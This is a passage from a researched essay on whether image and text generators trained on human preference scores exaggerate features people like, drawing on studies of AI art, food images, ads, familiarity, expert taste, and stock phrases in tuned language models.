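The generated pictures that the first group liked most also tended to be the ones that the second group could spot, with a correlation of 0.42 across the 50 pairs. The features that made a picture recognizable as generated don't seem to have reduced its appeal, and may have added to it. The correlation stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for differences in brightness, contrast and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are). These measures don't capture saturation or gloss, so either could still explain the correlation. But the human-made pictures could also have produced it. A drab old painting would make its partner both more attractive and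 easier to identify as computer-generated, whatever the partner looked like.

Some of the study's design choices favored the generator, DALL·E 2. Van Hees and colleagues left out the artists' famous works, removed the generator's clear failures, and showed every picture as a square of 200 by 200 pixels, which hides brushwork. Participants judged 100 pairs in about five minutes, or three seconds a pair. The study is therefore a fair guide to the quick choices that scorers learn from, but not to which pictures people would want to live with.

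Generated pictures had a smaller lead in a much larger test. In late 2024, the blog Astral Codex Ten asked its readers to judge whether each of 50 pictures was human-made (24 were) or generated (26 were), and then to name a favorite. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analyzed the responses of 11,123 people in *Beauty Is Human*. Of the 9,152 who named a favorite they had also judged, 55.6% chose a generated picture, compared with the 52% of pictures that were generated.

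One generated picture, *Riverside Cafe*, was the favorite of 642 people. Without it and the people who chose it, generated pictures made up 52.3% of the favorites and 51% of the remaining pictures. Removing one side's most popular picture is a harsh test, but it shows how much the generated pictures' lead depended on the organizer's selection.

The 1,278 people who loathed AI art in Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* leaned slightly towards human work as a group. Chen and colleagues found that only 47% of this group's favorites were generated, slightly less than the generated share of the pictures. The group's two most popular favorites were generated, but the article's claim that these people still preferred AI paintings doesn't hold for their favorites overall.

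The organizer also points out that he chose the generated pictures for their variety of style, so they leave out the "DALL-E house style" that may be what bothers people. In *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*, Lantz discusses the writer Max Read's broader objection that the quiz measures people's reactions to image files stripped of context, not to art. The organizer's caveat matters more for the AI look, because people can like generated pictures that lack the look and still dislike the look.

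### Who likes pictures that look generated

The quiz offers some evidence about whether people like a machine-made look. When the respondents most hostile to AI art chose a generated picture as their favorite, it was usually one that looked human. On average, 54% of other respondents had taken these favorites for human work, compared with 42% for all generated pictures. For the generated favorites of the respondents most positive about AI art, the figure was 38%. Some people therefore seem not to mind pictures that look generated, while others seem to avoid them even without a label.

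Among quiz takers who gave an opinion, 33% rated AI art negatively and 42% positively. They were readers of one blog who chose to take a quiz about AI art, so the split may be quite different among people in general.

Chen and colleagues also give a reason to interpret complaints about AI pictures cautiously. People judged their own favorite picture to be human-made 77% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures to be human-made 55% of the time. The gap was about as large for generated favorites as for human-made ones. If people tend to credit the pictures they like to humans, the pictures they think of as AI will disproportionately be ones they dislike. Someone could then sincerely complain about glossy AI pictures while enjoying other glossy pictures that they don't realize are AI-generated.

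This assumes that liking a picture affects who people think made it, but who they think made it could also affect how much they like it. People named their favorite after judging all the pictures, so they may have chosen from those they already believed humans had made. The study can't separate the two explanations.

### Food with and without the styling

Studies of food pictures bear more directly on gloss and color. For *Assessing the visual appeal of real/AI-generated food images*, Califano and Spence (2024) collected photographs of 15 foods from copyright-free databases and asked ChatGPT to replicate each one with DALL-E 3. They then had 297 people rate how appetizing the food looked on a nine-point scale. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw reversed labels, with real photographs labeled AI-generated and generated images labeled real. The averages below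 are derived from their published statistical model.

| Group | Real photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 5.35 | 5.68 |
| Correct labels | 6.01 | 5.78 |
| Reversed labels | 5.63 | 6.23 |

When the images weren't labeled, people rated the generated food about a third of a point more appetizing than the real food. The University of Oxford's *AI-generated food images look tastier than real ones* attributes this to features such as symmetry, glossiness, lighting and color. The experiment didn't vary these features, so the result isn't direct evidence of shared exaggeration. Califano and Spence observed that the generated images looked somewhat glossier, with warmer and more even light, and offered this as a possible explanation. The images also differed in content, because DALL-E 3 sometimes added more fries or whipped cream, and people may have preferred those images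 just because they showed more food.

The reversed labels make it possible to estimate the effects of the picture and the label separately. Let p be the advantage of a generated image over a real photograph, and l the advantage of a "real" label over an "AI" label. If the two effects simply add up, the generated images' lead is p − l with correct labels and p + l with reversed ones. The table gives

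$$p - l = -0.23, \qquad p + l = 0.61$$

so p is about 0.19 and l is about 0.42. In this study, the label mattered about twice as much as the picture.

Correct labels removed the generated images' lead, mostly because people rated the real photographs higher when they were labelled. People rated the generated images about the same with a correct label as with none, so they still liked the generated food when they knew what it was.

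In a separate test, 100 people saw each pair side by side, and between 62% and 91% of them identified the generated image, depending on the food. Many people in these recognition tests said they had looked for images that seemed too perfect. As with the DALL·E 2 paintings, people still preferred the generated version when nobody had asked them about AI, even though it looked visibly different from human work.

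A more recent study, *AI-generated food stimuli match real counterparts in perceived healthiness and calorie content* (Diel, Pimpini and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite preference. Its 87 participants saw 60 real pictures of food and 60 matching ones generated by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The pictures were unlabeled, but the participants knew that some were generated. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated the generated food about 11 points less realistic and were about 3 points less willing to eat it. Their ratings of healthiness and calorie content didn't differ significantly between the two sets.

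The prompts used in two studies offer some support for the view that people like the styling. Califano and Spence let DALL-E 3 style the food, and participants found the generated food more appetizing than real food. Diel and colleagues wanted plain research images, so they asked for natural pictures on a gray background and used descriptions such as "not artistic". Their participants found the generated food less appetizing than real food. The styling could explain these opposite results, but the researchers also used different generators, told participants different things and asked different questions. Diel and colleagues always asked about realism first, which may have made people less willing to eat food they had just called unrealistic.

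People rated the generated food more realistic than the real food in 14 of the 60 pairs, and they were more willing to eat it in 11 of those. They were less willing to eat it in 40 of the other 46. Diel and colleagues say this pattern is consistent with generated food acting as a superstimulus, but that they can't test the idea because they didn't vary realism themselves. The pattern is also only loosely connected to exaggeration, because an image that people find more realistic than a photograph need not exaggerate anything about the food, and an obviously exaggerated one may well seem less realistic.

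Mistakes in a generated image may put people off more than an obviously unrealistic style does. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Food Images Can Make People Feel Uncomfortable* (2025) describes a study in which 95 people rated 38 images. They found slightly flawed generated food the most unsettling, and found both real food and openly cartoonish or stylized generated food more pleasant.

### What the label does on its own

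Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Where does the bias begin?*, isolated the effect of the label by using only generated pictures. They made 200 paintings with another Google model, Gemini 3 Pro Image, and selected 94 that people couldn't reliably tell from human work. In each experiment, they labeled some of the paintings as human-made and others as AI-generated, and swapped the labels between participants.

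In the first experiment, 65 people rated 40 paintings on a seven-point scale. The paintings averaged 5.29 with a human label and 4.87 with an AI label. Figurative works scored 0.84 points higher than abstract ones, so style mattered about twice as much as the label. *Human creativity versus artificial intelligence* reports a similar effect between two groups of viewers, who gave artworks an overall score of 5.12 when the researchers attributed them to a human and 4.47 when they attributed them to AI. The difference was reliable for liking, sincerity and how moving the works were, but only marginal for beauty.

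The label seems to matter more when people stop to think. In Wang and colleagues' second experiment, one group saw each painting for half a second while keeping a four-digit number in mind, then rated it quickly. The other group looked for at least five seconds and thought about what the painting might mean. Ratings differed between labels by 0.11 points in the quick group and 0.45 in the slow one.

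Wang and colleagues conclude that the bias arises mainly during reflection. However, they may have strengthened it by telling the slow group to consider the intended creative meaning. Someone who believes a machine made a painting may reasonably decide it has no intended meaning. In a third experiment, adding a neutral description of about 30 words to each painting narrowed the gap.

These experiments show that a dislike of AI art can lower people's ratings of pictures that don't look generated. But that dislike doesn't explain complaints about the look very well, because people who use a generator already know its pictures are generated, and they object specifically to features like plastic skin or blurred backgrounds.

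A dislike of AI art also cannot explain much about the scorers. Most of their training data are choices between two generated images, so a general dislike of AI art would apply to both and mostly cancel out.

A more plausible version of the label argument is that the AI look has become a label. People who have learned that waxy skin usually means a generated picture may dislike the picture because they think it is generated, even if they would once have liked the skin. Removing the written label would then not remove its effect, and a blind test would measure both how people respond to the look and how they respond to believing the picture is generated.

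### Advertisements that look generated

Online advertising gives some evidence of the look's effect outside the laboratory. *AI in Disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) compared related human-made and AI-generated ads on Taboola's advertising platform. MediaPost reports that the data covered more than 500 million ad views and 3 million clicks. People clicked on 0.76% of the AI-generated ads they saw and 0.65% of the human-made ones, but the two kinds performed about equally well under tight statistical controls for differences such as advertiser, timing and audience.

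The ad's appearance made more difference. Generated ads that seemed human-made got the most clicks of any group. According to Magazine Manager's *Human Response*, which draws on Taboola's own account, ads that seemed AI-generated did worse even when people had made them. Common signs of AI were overly polished visuals, heavy color saturation and strong symmetry, which are close to the features of the AI look. A summary from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) also lists vivid colors as a sign people associate with AI.

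This result is stronger evidence against the view than complaints are, because people click quickly and needn't have strong opinions about AI art to do so. If people simply found polish and strong color attractive, ads with more of them should have gained clicks. The result would make sense if people disliked either the saturation itself or what they inferred from it about the ad.

It might also have little to do with either. Large, clear faces were the strongest sign that an ad was human-made, and faces may themselves attract clicks. Ads that looked generated may have done worse partly because fewer of them showed a face. The ads' looks weren't randomly assigned, and people click on things that make them curious as well as things they find beautiful. Taboola has a commercial interest in showing that generated ads can work, although it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the penalty for looking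 artificial.

### Preferring generated images and preferring more optimization

These studies compare generated pictures with human-made ones, or the same pictures under different labels. The main weakness of the case is that none of them varies how strongly the generator was optimized. People may prefer a DALL·E 2 landscape to a minor Monet because of its composition, subject or cleaner outlines. We couldn't infer from that whether they would like the generator's landscapes even more after another thousand steps of training against a scorer.

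A generator can win such a comparison even after it has exaggerated its images too much. In the earlier worked example, people still preferred the images to the starting ones for some time after saturation passed its best level, and the same could happen against human-made pictures. So a blind comparison with human work can show that people accept some exaggeration, but not that they want all of it.

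Comparisons between trained and untrained versions of one generator are more relevant, but their results conflict. In the test by Prabhudesai and colleagues, people choosing quickly preferred the trained version. In the test by Shen and colleagues, people grading carefully preferred the trained version only when the training included the team's correction.

Van Hees and colleagues propose an experiment that would address both problems by changing the features of generated art in steps and varying whether people think a human made it. Applied to gloss or saturation, this would give a human preference function like those biologists measure in animals. If the curve peaked at the same saturation under the human and AI labels but was lower under the AI label, that label would be reducing people's ratings without changing how much color they like. If the peak moved to a lower saturation under the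 AI label, people would be judging the color itself differently because they believed a machine had chosen it.

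## Whether a quick preference lasts, and whether experts share it

Even a preference curve of that kind would describe only what people like at the time they are tested. Someone may pick the more saturated landscape in three seconds and tire of it within a month, and a trained painter may never have liked it. Whether strong optimization departs from what people like therefore depends on which of these judgments counts. The case that people like the exaggerated image rests mostly on quick choices, while critics of the AI look usually have in mind a lasting judgment, or that of someone who has looked closely at many pictures.

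### Why scorers learn the first glance

Most preference scorers are trained on people's quick choices between two images shown side by side. These choices don't show whether someone would still like the chosen image a week later.

Putting two things side by side changes which of their differences matter. The behavioral scientist Christopher Hsee (1996) asked people what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered $27 for the larger one and $19 for the smaller. People who saw only one offered $20 for the larger and $24 for the smaller. Hsee argued that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 20,000, but everyone can tell that a torn cover is bad.

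Saturation may work like the number of entries. Few people looking at a single picture of a sunset could say whether the orange is a little too strong, but next to a duller version the difference is obvious. Waxy skin is more like the torn cover, since people can notice it without a comparison. If so, color counts for more in side-by-side choices than when people see one picture alone, as they usually do in an article or on a wall. Hsee and Jiao Zhang (2004) use the term distinction bias for the general tendency of people comparing two options to overestimate how much the difference will matter once they have only one.

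This is an inference from dictionaries to pictures, and the effect could also be the opposite, because a garish picture may look worse next to a natural one. Side-by-side comparison can't be the only cause of the AI look, since Krea's developers found much of the same bias in the LAION predictor, which learned from ratings of single images.

Human tests of training on HPSv2 and its successor gave conflicting results. The trained generator did better with raters who chose between pairs, which fits the idea, but the tests also differed in other ways. A better-controlled test would have the same people judge the same optimized images both ways.

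### Seeing the same picture again

The best-known evidence that people come to like pictures they have seen before is from the psychologist James Cutting (2003). In 980 books from Cornell University's libraries, he and an assistant found 4,232 reproductions of 132 Impressionist works. He used the number of reproductions of each work as a rough measure of how often people had seen it. He showed 166 students pairs of similar works by the same artist, for about eight seconds a pair. They preferred the more widely reproduced work 59% of the time, although they said they recognized fewer than 3% of the images.

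Publishers may reproduce the better paintings more often, so Cutting also tested whether he could change what students liked. Over 21 lectures, he showed one class the rarer work of each pair four times and the more common work once, for about two seconds each time. When 116 of these students later chose between the works in 51 pairs, they preferred the more common one 48% of the time, compared with 57% for an earlier class that hadn't seen the slides. Students took the test 12 to 84 days after seeing the slides, so a few brief viewings can affect choices weeks later. But the extra viewings only made the rarer works about as popular as the common ones, and we can infer little from four viewings of a good painting about how people would respond to a glossy one after fifty.

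Cutting also tested children aged six to nine, who preferred the more widely reproduced work only 51% of the time. Their choices weren't random, and he thought they liked brighter colors. The students' choices had no clear relation to the images' average brightness or to their average amounts of red, green and blue. People may start out liking bright color and lose some of that liking with experience. But these averages are a crude measure of color, and Cutting had matched the works in each pair for style and subject, so the pairs may have differed little in color.

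Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) argue in *How do you know if ‘bad’ art really is bad?* that whether familiarity increases liking depends on the quality of the work. If they are right, people may not warm to the AI look as it spreads. They repeated Cutting's classroom method with landscapes by John Everett Millais, a respected nineteenth-century English painter, and Thomas Kinkade, a popular American painter of glowing cottages and gardens whose work many critics despised. A control group saw each painting once, for six seconds. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment*, a philosophy paper that disputes the study's conclusion, gives the average ratings on a ten-point scale.

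| Group | Kinkade | Millais |
|---|---|---|
| Saw each painting once | 5.80 | 5.22 |
| Saw paintings repeatedly over a semester | 4.92 | 5.67 |

The control group liked Kinkade's paintings more than Millais's, while the group with repeated viewings liked Millais's more. Of the pictures in these experiments, Kinkade's warm, luminous scenes most resemble glossy generated ones. Critics of the AI look would predict this pattern, in which people prefer the showier picture at first but it then loses its appeal.

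The evidence for the pattern is weaker than the table suggests. The fall for Kinkade was statistically significant, but the rise for Millais was not, although Matthew Kieran, one of the researchers, presented it as a finding in the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it*. The researchers also found no significant difference between the effects of exposure on good and bad art. Students in the repeated-viewing group gave lower ratings to paintings they had seen five times than to those they had seen once, for both artists, though the difference for Millais could have been chance.

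A simpler explanation is that the students may have come to like Kinkade's paintings less because they grew tired of his style, without finding anything wrong with it, much as gull chicks tired of the red spot. They saw his style far more often, since 48 of the 60 paintings in the study were his and 12 were by Millais.

Meskin and colleagues suggest a rough test of quality, in which a work is probably bad if people like it less with repeated viewing. When planning a follow-up experiment, they considered using paintings by Armen Eloyan as examples of bad art, but dropped them because they came to like them. Excluding paintings for this reason makes the test circular, because it removes possible examples of bad art that people come to like.

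Another possibility is that repetition strengthens whatever people felt at first. *Mere Exposure Leads to Less Liking for Negative Stimuli* (Pestonji-Dixon, Graf and Tran, 2019) reports that people liked unpleasant images less after repeated exposures too brief to notice. This effect can't easily explain the Kinkade result, because the control group's rating was slightly above the middle of the scale.

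### When repetition becomes tiresome

In laboratory experiments, liking often rises over the first few exposures and then falls. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne (1970) attributed this to two opposing processes, in which a new stimulus becomes easier and more comfortable to take in while boredom slowly builds. Simple images should tire people sooner, because there is less left to notice. Robert Bornstein's 1989 review partly supports this, since six of the nine studies that compared simple and complex stimuli found that exposure increased liking more for complex ones. Smooth images with little detail might therefore lose their appeal sooner than more detailed ones, although none of these studies used generated images.

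Repeated exposure often doesn't raise liking for art, even at first. Smith (2025), in *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences*, cites meta-analyses in which exposure raised liking by 0.22 standard deviations for Chinese characters and 0.41 for polygons, but seemed to have little effect on liking for works of art. In her own experiments with abstract paintings, repetition didn't raise liking, and after three repetitions people found the paintings less moving. Her results are hard to reconcile with Cutting's unless small amounts of exposure over years work differently from a few repetitions in one experiment.

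Suppose that people give a glossy picture 6 and a plain one 5 when they first see them. Each further viewing takes 0.1 off the glossy picture's rating and 0.02 off the plain one's. The difference after k further viewings is

$$1 - 0.08\,k$$

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 73% of people would choose the glossy picture at first sight. By the thirteenth further viewing, people enjoy the plain one slightly more, but their total enjoyment of the glossy picture stays higher until the twenty-sixth. The glossy picture therefore suits an advertisement that most people see once, but not a bedroom wall.

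A scorer trained on first choices would learn a gap of 1 between these pictures. It would learn the same gap whether the glossy picture never lost its appeal or lost it all in a day. First choices don't depend on how quickly people tire of a picture, so collecting more of them wouldn't help distinguish these cases.

Most of these experiments repeat a single image, but someone who uses a generator every day sees hundreds of different images with much the same light and texture. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* discusses a related objection to Cutting from the philosopher Bence Nanay, that coming to like one Monet through exposure isn't the same as coming to like Impressionism. Boredom with one picture may also differ from boredom with a style. The Kinkade study comes closer to testing a style because it included many of his paintings, but it wasn't designed to separate responses to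 a single picture from responses to a style.

Smith's other experiments suggest that a picture can matter to someone partly for reasons that aren't visible in it. She asked people how moved they were by 32 abstract paintings and whether each one brought back a personal memory. In one study of 39 people, paintings that brought back a memory were rated about one point more moving on a five-point scale. The difference appeared even when people rated the paintings before Smith asked about memories, so her question can't have caused it. Requiring people to find a memory for every painting didn't raise the ratings in the same way. A scorer given only the image and the prompt can't predict which pictures will bring back a memory for a particular person.

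### How far people agree

A single score can't represent people's lasting judgments if those judgments differ too much. How much people agree depends on what they are judging. *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) found that people largely agreed on which faces and natural landscapes they preferred, but differed much more about paintings and architecture.

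People's preferences in art differed from one another's, but this wasn't just careless answering. When people judged the same images again, their answers were about as consistent for art as for faces. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2018) suggests that tastes in art and architecture may not converge because the features of artworks and buildings have no clear relevance to most people's lives, unlike the features of a face or a place to live.

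We can work out what this means for a scorer. Suppose each person's rating of an image is the sum of a part that everyone shares, a part that is stable but personal, and random error. If two people's ratings have a correlation of ρ, the shared part accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance. The best possible general scorer would predict the shared part exactly, and its correlation with one person's ratings would be

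$$\sqrt{\rho}$$

A perfect personal scorer would also predict the stable personal part, so its accuracy can't exceed the square root of the correlation between a person's first and second ratings. The table uses made-up correlations, with a repeat correlation of 0.8 for both kinds of image.

| Kind of image | Correlation between two people | Best general scorer | Best personal scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
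| Faces | 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Artworks | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

Given these numbers, a general scorer does fairly well on faces, and personalizing it would help much more with art. Developers who test mainly on portraits and scenery could therefore conclude that taste is largely shared, which would be wrong for illustrations. The pluralists' objection is stronger for art than for a plain request for a picture of a mountain lake.

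Even if people all prefer the same radiant face in a single session, they could all tire of it later. The repeat ratings show that people's preferences are consistent over the interval between the two tests, but they don't show how those preferences change after months of similar pictures.

### What training changes

People with training in art tend to like different pictures from people without it. Frank Barron and George Welsh (1952) found that artists preferred complex, asymmetrical line drawings, while people in general preferred simple, symmetrical ones. Andrew Winston and Gerald Cupchik (1992) found that inexperienced viewers preferred popular art and valued pleasant feelings, while experienced viewers preferred high art and put more value on challenge. Krea complains that public preference data favor symmetry and bland composition, which is close to what would be expected of untrained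 raters, given these studies.

Art training may change considered judgments more than first reactions. Hanna Weichselbaum, Helmut Leder and Ulrich Ansorge (2018) measured people's responses to symmetrical and asymmetrical patterns with a fast sorting task and with beauty ratings. In the sorting task, people with more art expertise showed the same preference for symmetry as people with less. However, they rated the asymmetrical patterns as more beautiful than people with less expertise did.

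If this holds for gloss and color, a scorer trained on experts' quick choices might be much the same as one trained on anyone else's. HPSv3 is a limited example. Its raters had to agree with professional artists on test pairs, but the scorer still rated clean pictures above deliberately grainy photographs. To learn what experts see in a picture, developers may have to give them time to look at it.

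Experts may see more than other people do, or they may only have learned what to admire. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued in *Distinction* (1979) that taste in art follows class and education, and serves partly to set people apart from those below them. Knowledge can also mislead people. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* describes an experiment by Frédéric Brochet in which tasters called a wine complex and balanced when he presented it as a great wine, and simple and unbalanced when he presented the same wine as a table wine. An art expert who knows that glossy images usually come from a machine may similarly find fault with a picture they would have praised in a gallery.

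It would help to know whether trained viewers dislike strong optimization in particular. Shen and colleagues used trained annotators and experts, but the criteria included realism and detail. The results therefore show that the images failed those criteria, not that expertise leads people to reject glossy images unprompted.

### Which judgment should count

The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) that some people are better judges of art than others. A good judge notices fine differences, has practice, has compared many works, and is free of prejudice. Hume took the standard of taste to be the joint verdict of such judges, and he thought admiration across centuries and countries was strong evidence that a work was good. He also described a "florid and superficial" kind of beauty that pleases at first but soon loses its appeal, which is close to what critics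 say about the AI look.

Hume illustrates fine discernment with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a barrel of wine, and both call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap at the bottom. The key shows that both men were right, but it's harder to say what would settle a disagreement over saturated color. Without similar evidence, we may end up choosing judges because they like good art and calling the art good because those judges like it.

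The test of time has a similar problem. If exposure increases liking, as Cutting's experiments suggest, famous works may stay popular partly because publishers keep reproducing them. Their survival would be weaker evidence of quality than Hume supposed. Cutting assumed that works in the canon deserve their place, but that many works outside it are just as worthy.

The opposing view is that no one's preference outranks anyone else's. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham held that push-pin, a children's game, was as valuable as music and poetry if it gave as much pleasure. On this view, a developer has no reason to give an art historian's choice more weight than a teenager's, and calling the popular picture vulgar is no argument against it.

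A developer following Hume would collect judgments from practiced viewers who have had time to look and compare. Krea's in-house raters, who know the model's weaknesses, are a step toward this, although a fixed group can have its own prejudices. Hume also accepted that a reader might love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at any age, so even ideal judges wouldn't always agree, and their ratings might not give a scorer a single target.

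Bentham's view seems to favor the ordinary preference scorer, which gives each rater's choice the same weight. But Bentham counted how long a pleasure lasts as well as how strong it is, so giving people equal weight doesn't make their reaction in the first three seconds final. If someone picks a glossy picture on Monday and is sick of it by Friday, counting only Monday's choice leaves out how they felt later in the week. The two views disagree about experts, but both give a developer a reason to ask people again later.

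Neither target would remove the engineers' problem. A scorer trained on lasting judgments would still have to extrapolate to images unlike those people had judged. It might have to extrapolate more often, because each judgment would take weeks to collect, making the dataset much smaller. Developers could combine a large set of quick choices with a small set of later ones, but they would have to learn from the small set how first impressions go wrong.

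No published study seems to have followed people's liking for heavily optimized images over weeks. Researchers could take several checkpoints from one training run and randomly assign each participant to one. Half the participants would have a single image as their phone's background for two months, and the other half would get a new image from their assigned checkpoint every day. Everyone would rate their images at intervals, and at the start and end would choose between images from different checkpoints shown side by side.

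If people preferred the most optimized images at the start but the milder ones by the second month, their preferences would match the scorer's ratings only at first sight. If they still preferred the most optimized images in the second month, most people would probably not share the critics' taste. If that preference lasted among people who kept one image but not among people who got a new one each day, the problem would be the sameness of the style more than the gloss of any one picture.

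## Whether writing scored by preference models shows the same pattern

Several image scorers are versions of CLIP, and many learned from similar pictures, so a few shared faults could account for much of the AI look. Prose is a separate test because text scorers start from language models and learn from people's choices between answers, stories or summaries. Prose also has no saturation or skin to exaggerate. If generated prose is exaggerated too, the cause is probably training on learned preferences in general. The comparison with gull chicks fits prose less well if the prose is only repetitive.

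### Stock names, phrases and grammar

Stories written by language models often include a heroine named Elara and the phrase "barely above a whisper." To measure such habits, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, had Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, write 2,000 pieces from creative-writing prompts. They then compared how often words and phrases appeared in those pieces and in human text.

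| Word or phrase | Frequency relative to human text |
|---|---|
| Elara | 85,513 times |
| unsettlingly | 3,833 times |
| shimmered | 2,882 times |
| heart hammered ribs | 1,192 times |
| voice trembling slightly | 731 times |
| felt profound sense | 550 times |

(The researchers dropped words like "the" and "against" before counting phrases, so the fourth row covers hearts that hammer against ribs.)

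The largest ratios reflect how rare a word is in human writing more than how often the model uses it. If people write a name once in 100 million words, a model that writes it once in 1,170 words gets a ratio of about 85,500. The human baseline for single words also covers text of all kinds, where words like "shimmer" are rarer than in fiction, so part of those ratios reflects the difference between fiction and other writing. The baseline for phrases is a fairer comparison because it consists of stories from Reddit and books from Project Gutenberg.

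Sentence patterns are overused much less. Sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" are 6.3 times as common in some models' output as in human writing. Paech and colleagues also found that models from the same family have similar stock phrases, which differ between families. So these phrases can't all come from a taste that every reader shares, though readers could still share a taste for phrases of that kind.

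The grammar is more uniform across model families. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that models use longer words than people do in every kind of text it tested. They also use more adjectives before nouns, more present participle clauses ("closing the door, she left") and more nominalizations ("the closure of the door"), with exceptions mainly in fiction. Models make similar changes when they revise other people's writing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), three models revised people's essay drafts and raised the number of adjectives by 57–90% while cutting pronouns by 40–60%. Even when they were supposed to make minimal edits, the models raised the number of adjectives by at least 40%. People who revised the essays typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

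### Before and after preference training

If a model writes differently from people, preference training may not be the cause, because the difference could have arisen earlier in training. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. They then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and finally train it on people's preferences, either with a scorer or with DPO.

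Base models seem to write more like people than tuned models do. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarizes a study by Reinhart and colleagues in which tuned models used present participle clauses two to five times as often as people did. The base versions of Llama, Meta's open model, came closer to human text than the tuned versions did.

Juzek and Ward made the same comparison for single words in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave a base and a tuned version of Llama 3.2 the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts and had each write the rest.

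| Word | Base model, uses per million words | Tuned model, uses per million words |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

A rate of 0.6 seems to correspond to a single use, so the 84-fold rise for "nuanced" is very uncertain. "Radar" is on the list because several of the abstracts were about radar and only the tuned model took up the word. But the general pattern is solid, because the tuned model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and 813 of them were also significantly more frequent than in the abstracts' real second halves. Tuning therefore moved the model's vocabulary away from human usage.

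It is less clear which part of the tuning did this. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause, because they know of no evidence that the other steps lead to overused words. But the earlier stage, fine-tuning on examples, reduces variety about as much, and it uses no preference data. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested the Tulu 3 models, whose developers released a version from each stage of training. They had each version write poems from the same opening lines and scored how much the poems differed in meaning, where zero means no difference. The base model scored 45.4%. Fine-tuning on examples cut this to 20.8%, and preference training with DPO cut it to 10.8%, so each stage roughly halved the score.

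*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also traces a loss of variety to instruction tuning. When several options should have been equally likely, tuned models gave the same one more than 94% of the time. On some prompts, the log-probabilities of the favored option and its alternative differed by over 14, making the favored option more than a million times as likely.

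The way a developer trains on preferences also matters. Paech and colleagues trained Gemma on pairs in which the rejected word began a stock phrase and the preferred word did not. DPO reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary to between 74% and 91% of its original level, depending on how many phrases they tried to remove. Their own method stops widening the gap between the two words once the preferred one is ahead by a set margin, and it holds the scores of unrelated words near their starting values. With the same pairs, it kept variety at 95–101%. This is good evidence for the engineers' view that some of the damage comes from training that has no stopping point, whatever the preferences are.

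### A taste for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues propose that the preferences themselves are also to blame. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to take in, so raters may choose the more typical of two equally good texts. The researchers measure how typical a text is by its probability under a base model. Write u(x) for how good a text really is and p₀(x) for this probability. Leaving out a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, the learned score is then

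$$r(x) = u(x) + \alpha \log p_0(x)$$

where α is the strength of the bias. If training starts from the same base model, putting this score into the formula for the best KL-penalized distribution gives

$$p^*(x) \propto p_0(x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{u(x)/\beta}$$

Among equally good texts, the second factor is constant, so the model's distribution is the base model's raised to a power above one. This makes likely texts more likely and unlikely ones rarer. In one of the paper's examples, a model was asked five times for a joke about cars, and each time the car got a flat tire because it ran over a fork in the road.

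To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but the more typical one tended to be rated more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. In four other datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one 54–62% of the time.

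These results show that people's choices correlate with typicality, but not that people prefer answers because they are typical. Two correct answers can still differ in clarity, and clear writing is probably both more typical and better. The other four datasets are weaker evidence because their pairs weren't matched for correctness, and GPT-4, a language model, made the judgments in one of them.

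The size of the effect is also uncertain because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, but the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token. For a text of n tokens, the average is n times smaller, so α in the formula should be 0.57/n. For a 20-token joke, that is about 0.03.

| | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| α = 0.57, applied to the whole text | 96.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
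| α = 0.57, applied to the average per token | 54.7% | 28.4% | 16.9% |

With the value the data support, the bias barely changes how often the model tells each joke, and it affects longer texts even less. A much weaker KL penalty would make the effect larger. The bias is probably real, but this estimate doesn't show that it causes most of the collapse.

A strong enough bias of this kind could explain Elara. Suppose a base model chooses among 1,000 names, giving one a probability of 1% and the rest about 0.1% each. Cubing these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 puts the first name in about half of all stories. A name that is rare in human writing can therefore appear in a large share of the model's stories, as long as the base model already chose it much more often than any other name.

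The same process can't easily explain "nuanced". The base model used the word about once in over a million words, so it was hardly ever the model's most likely choice. Making likely words more likely should have made it even rarer. Something in the later training must have favored the word itself, or the kind of sentence it appears in.

Changing the prompt can recover much of the lost variety. When Zhang and colleagues asked the DPO-tuned Tulu model for five responses with a probability for each, instead of a single response, the variety of its poems rose to about two thirds of the base model's level. People also rated pairs of jokes from other models as less alike, at 3.01 with the new prompts and 1.83 with ordinary ones, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Tuning seems to have changed which answer the models give first more than the range of answers they can give.

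### Length, lists and favorite words

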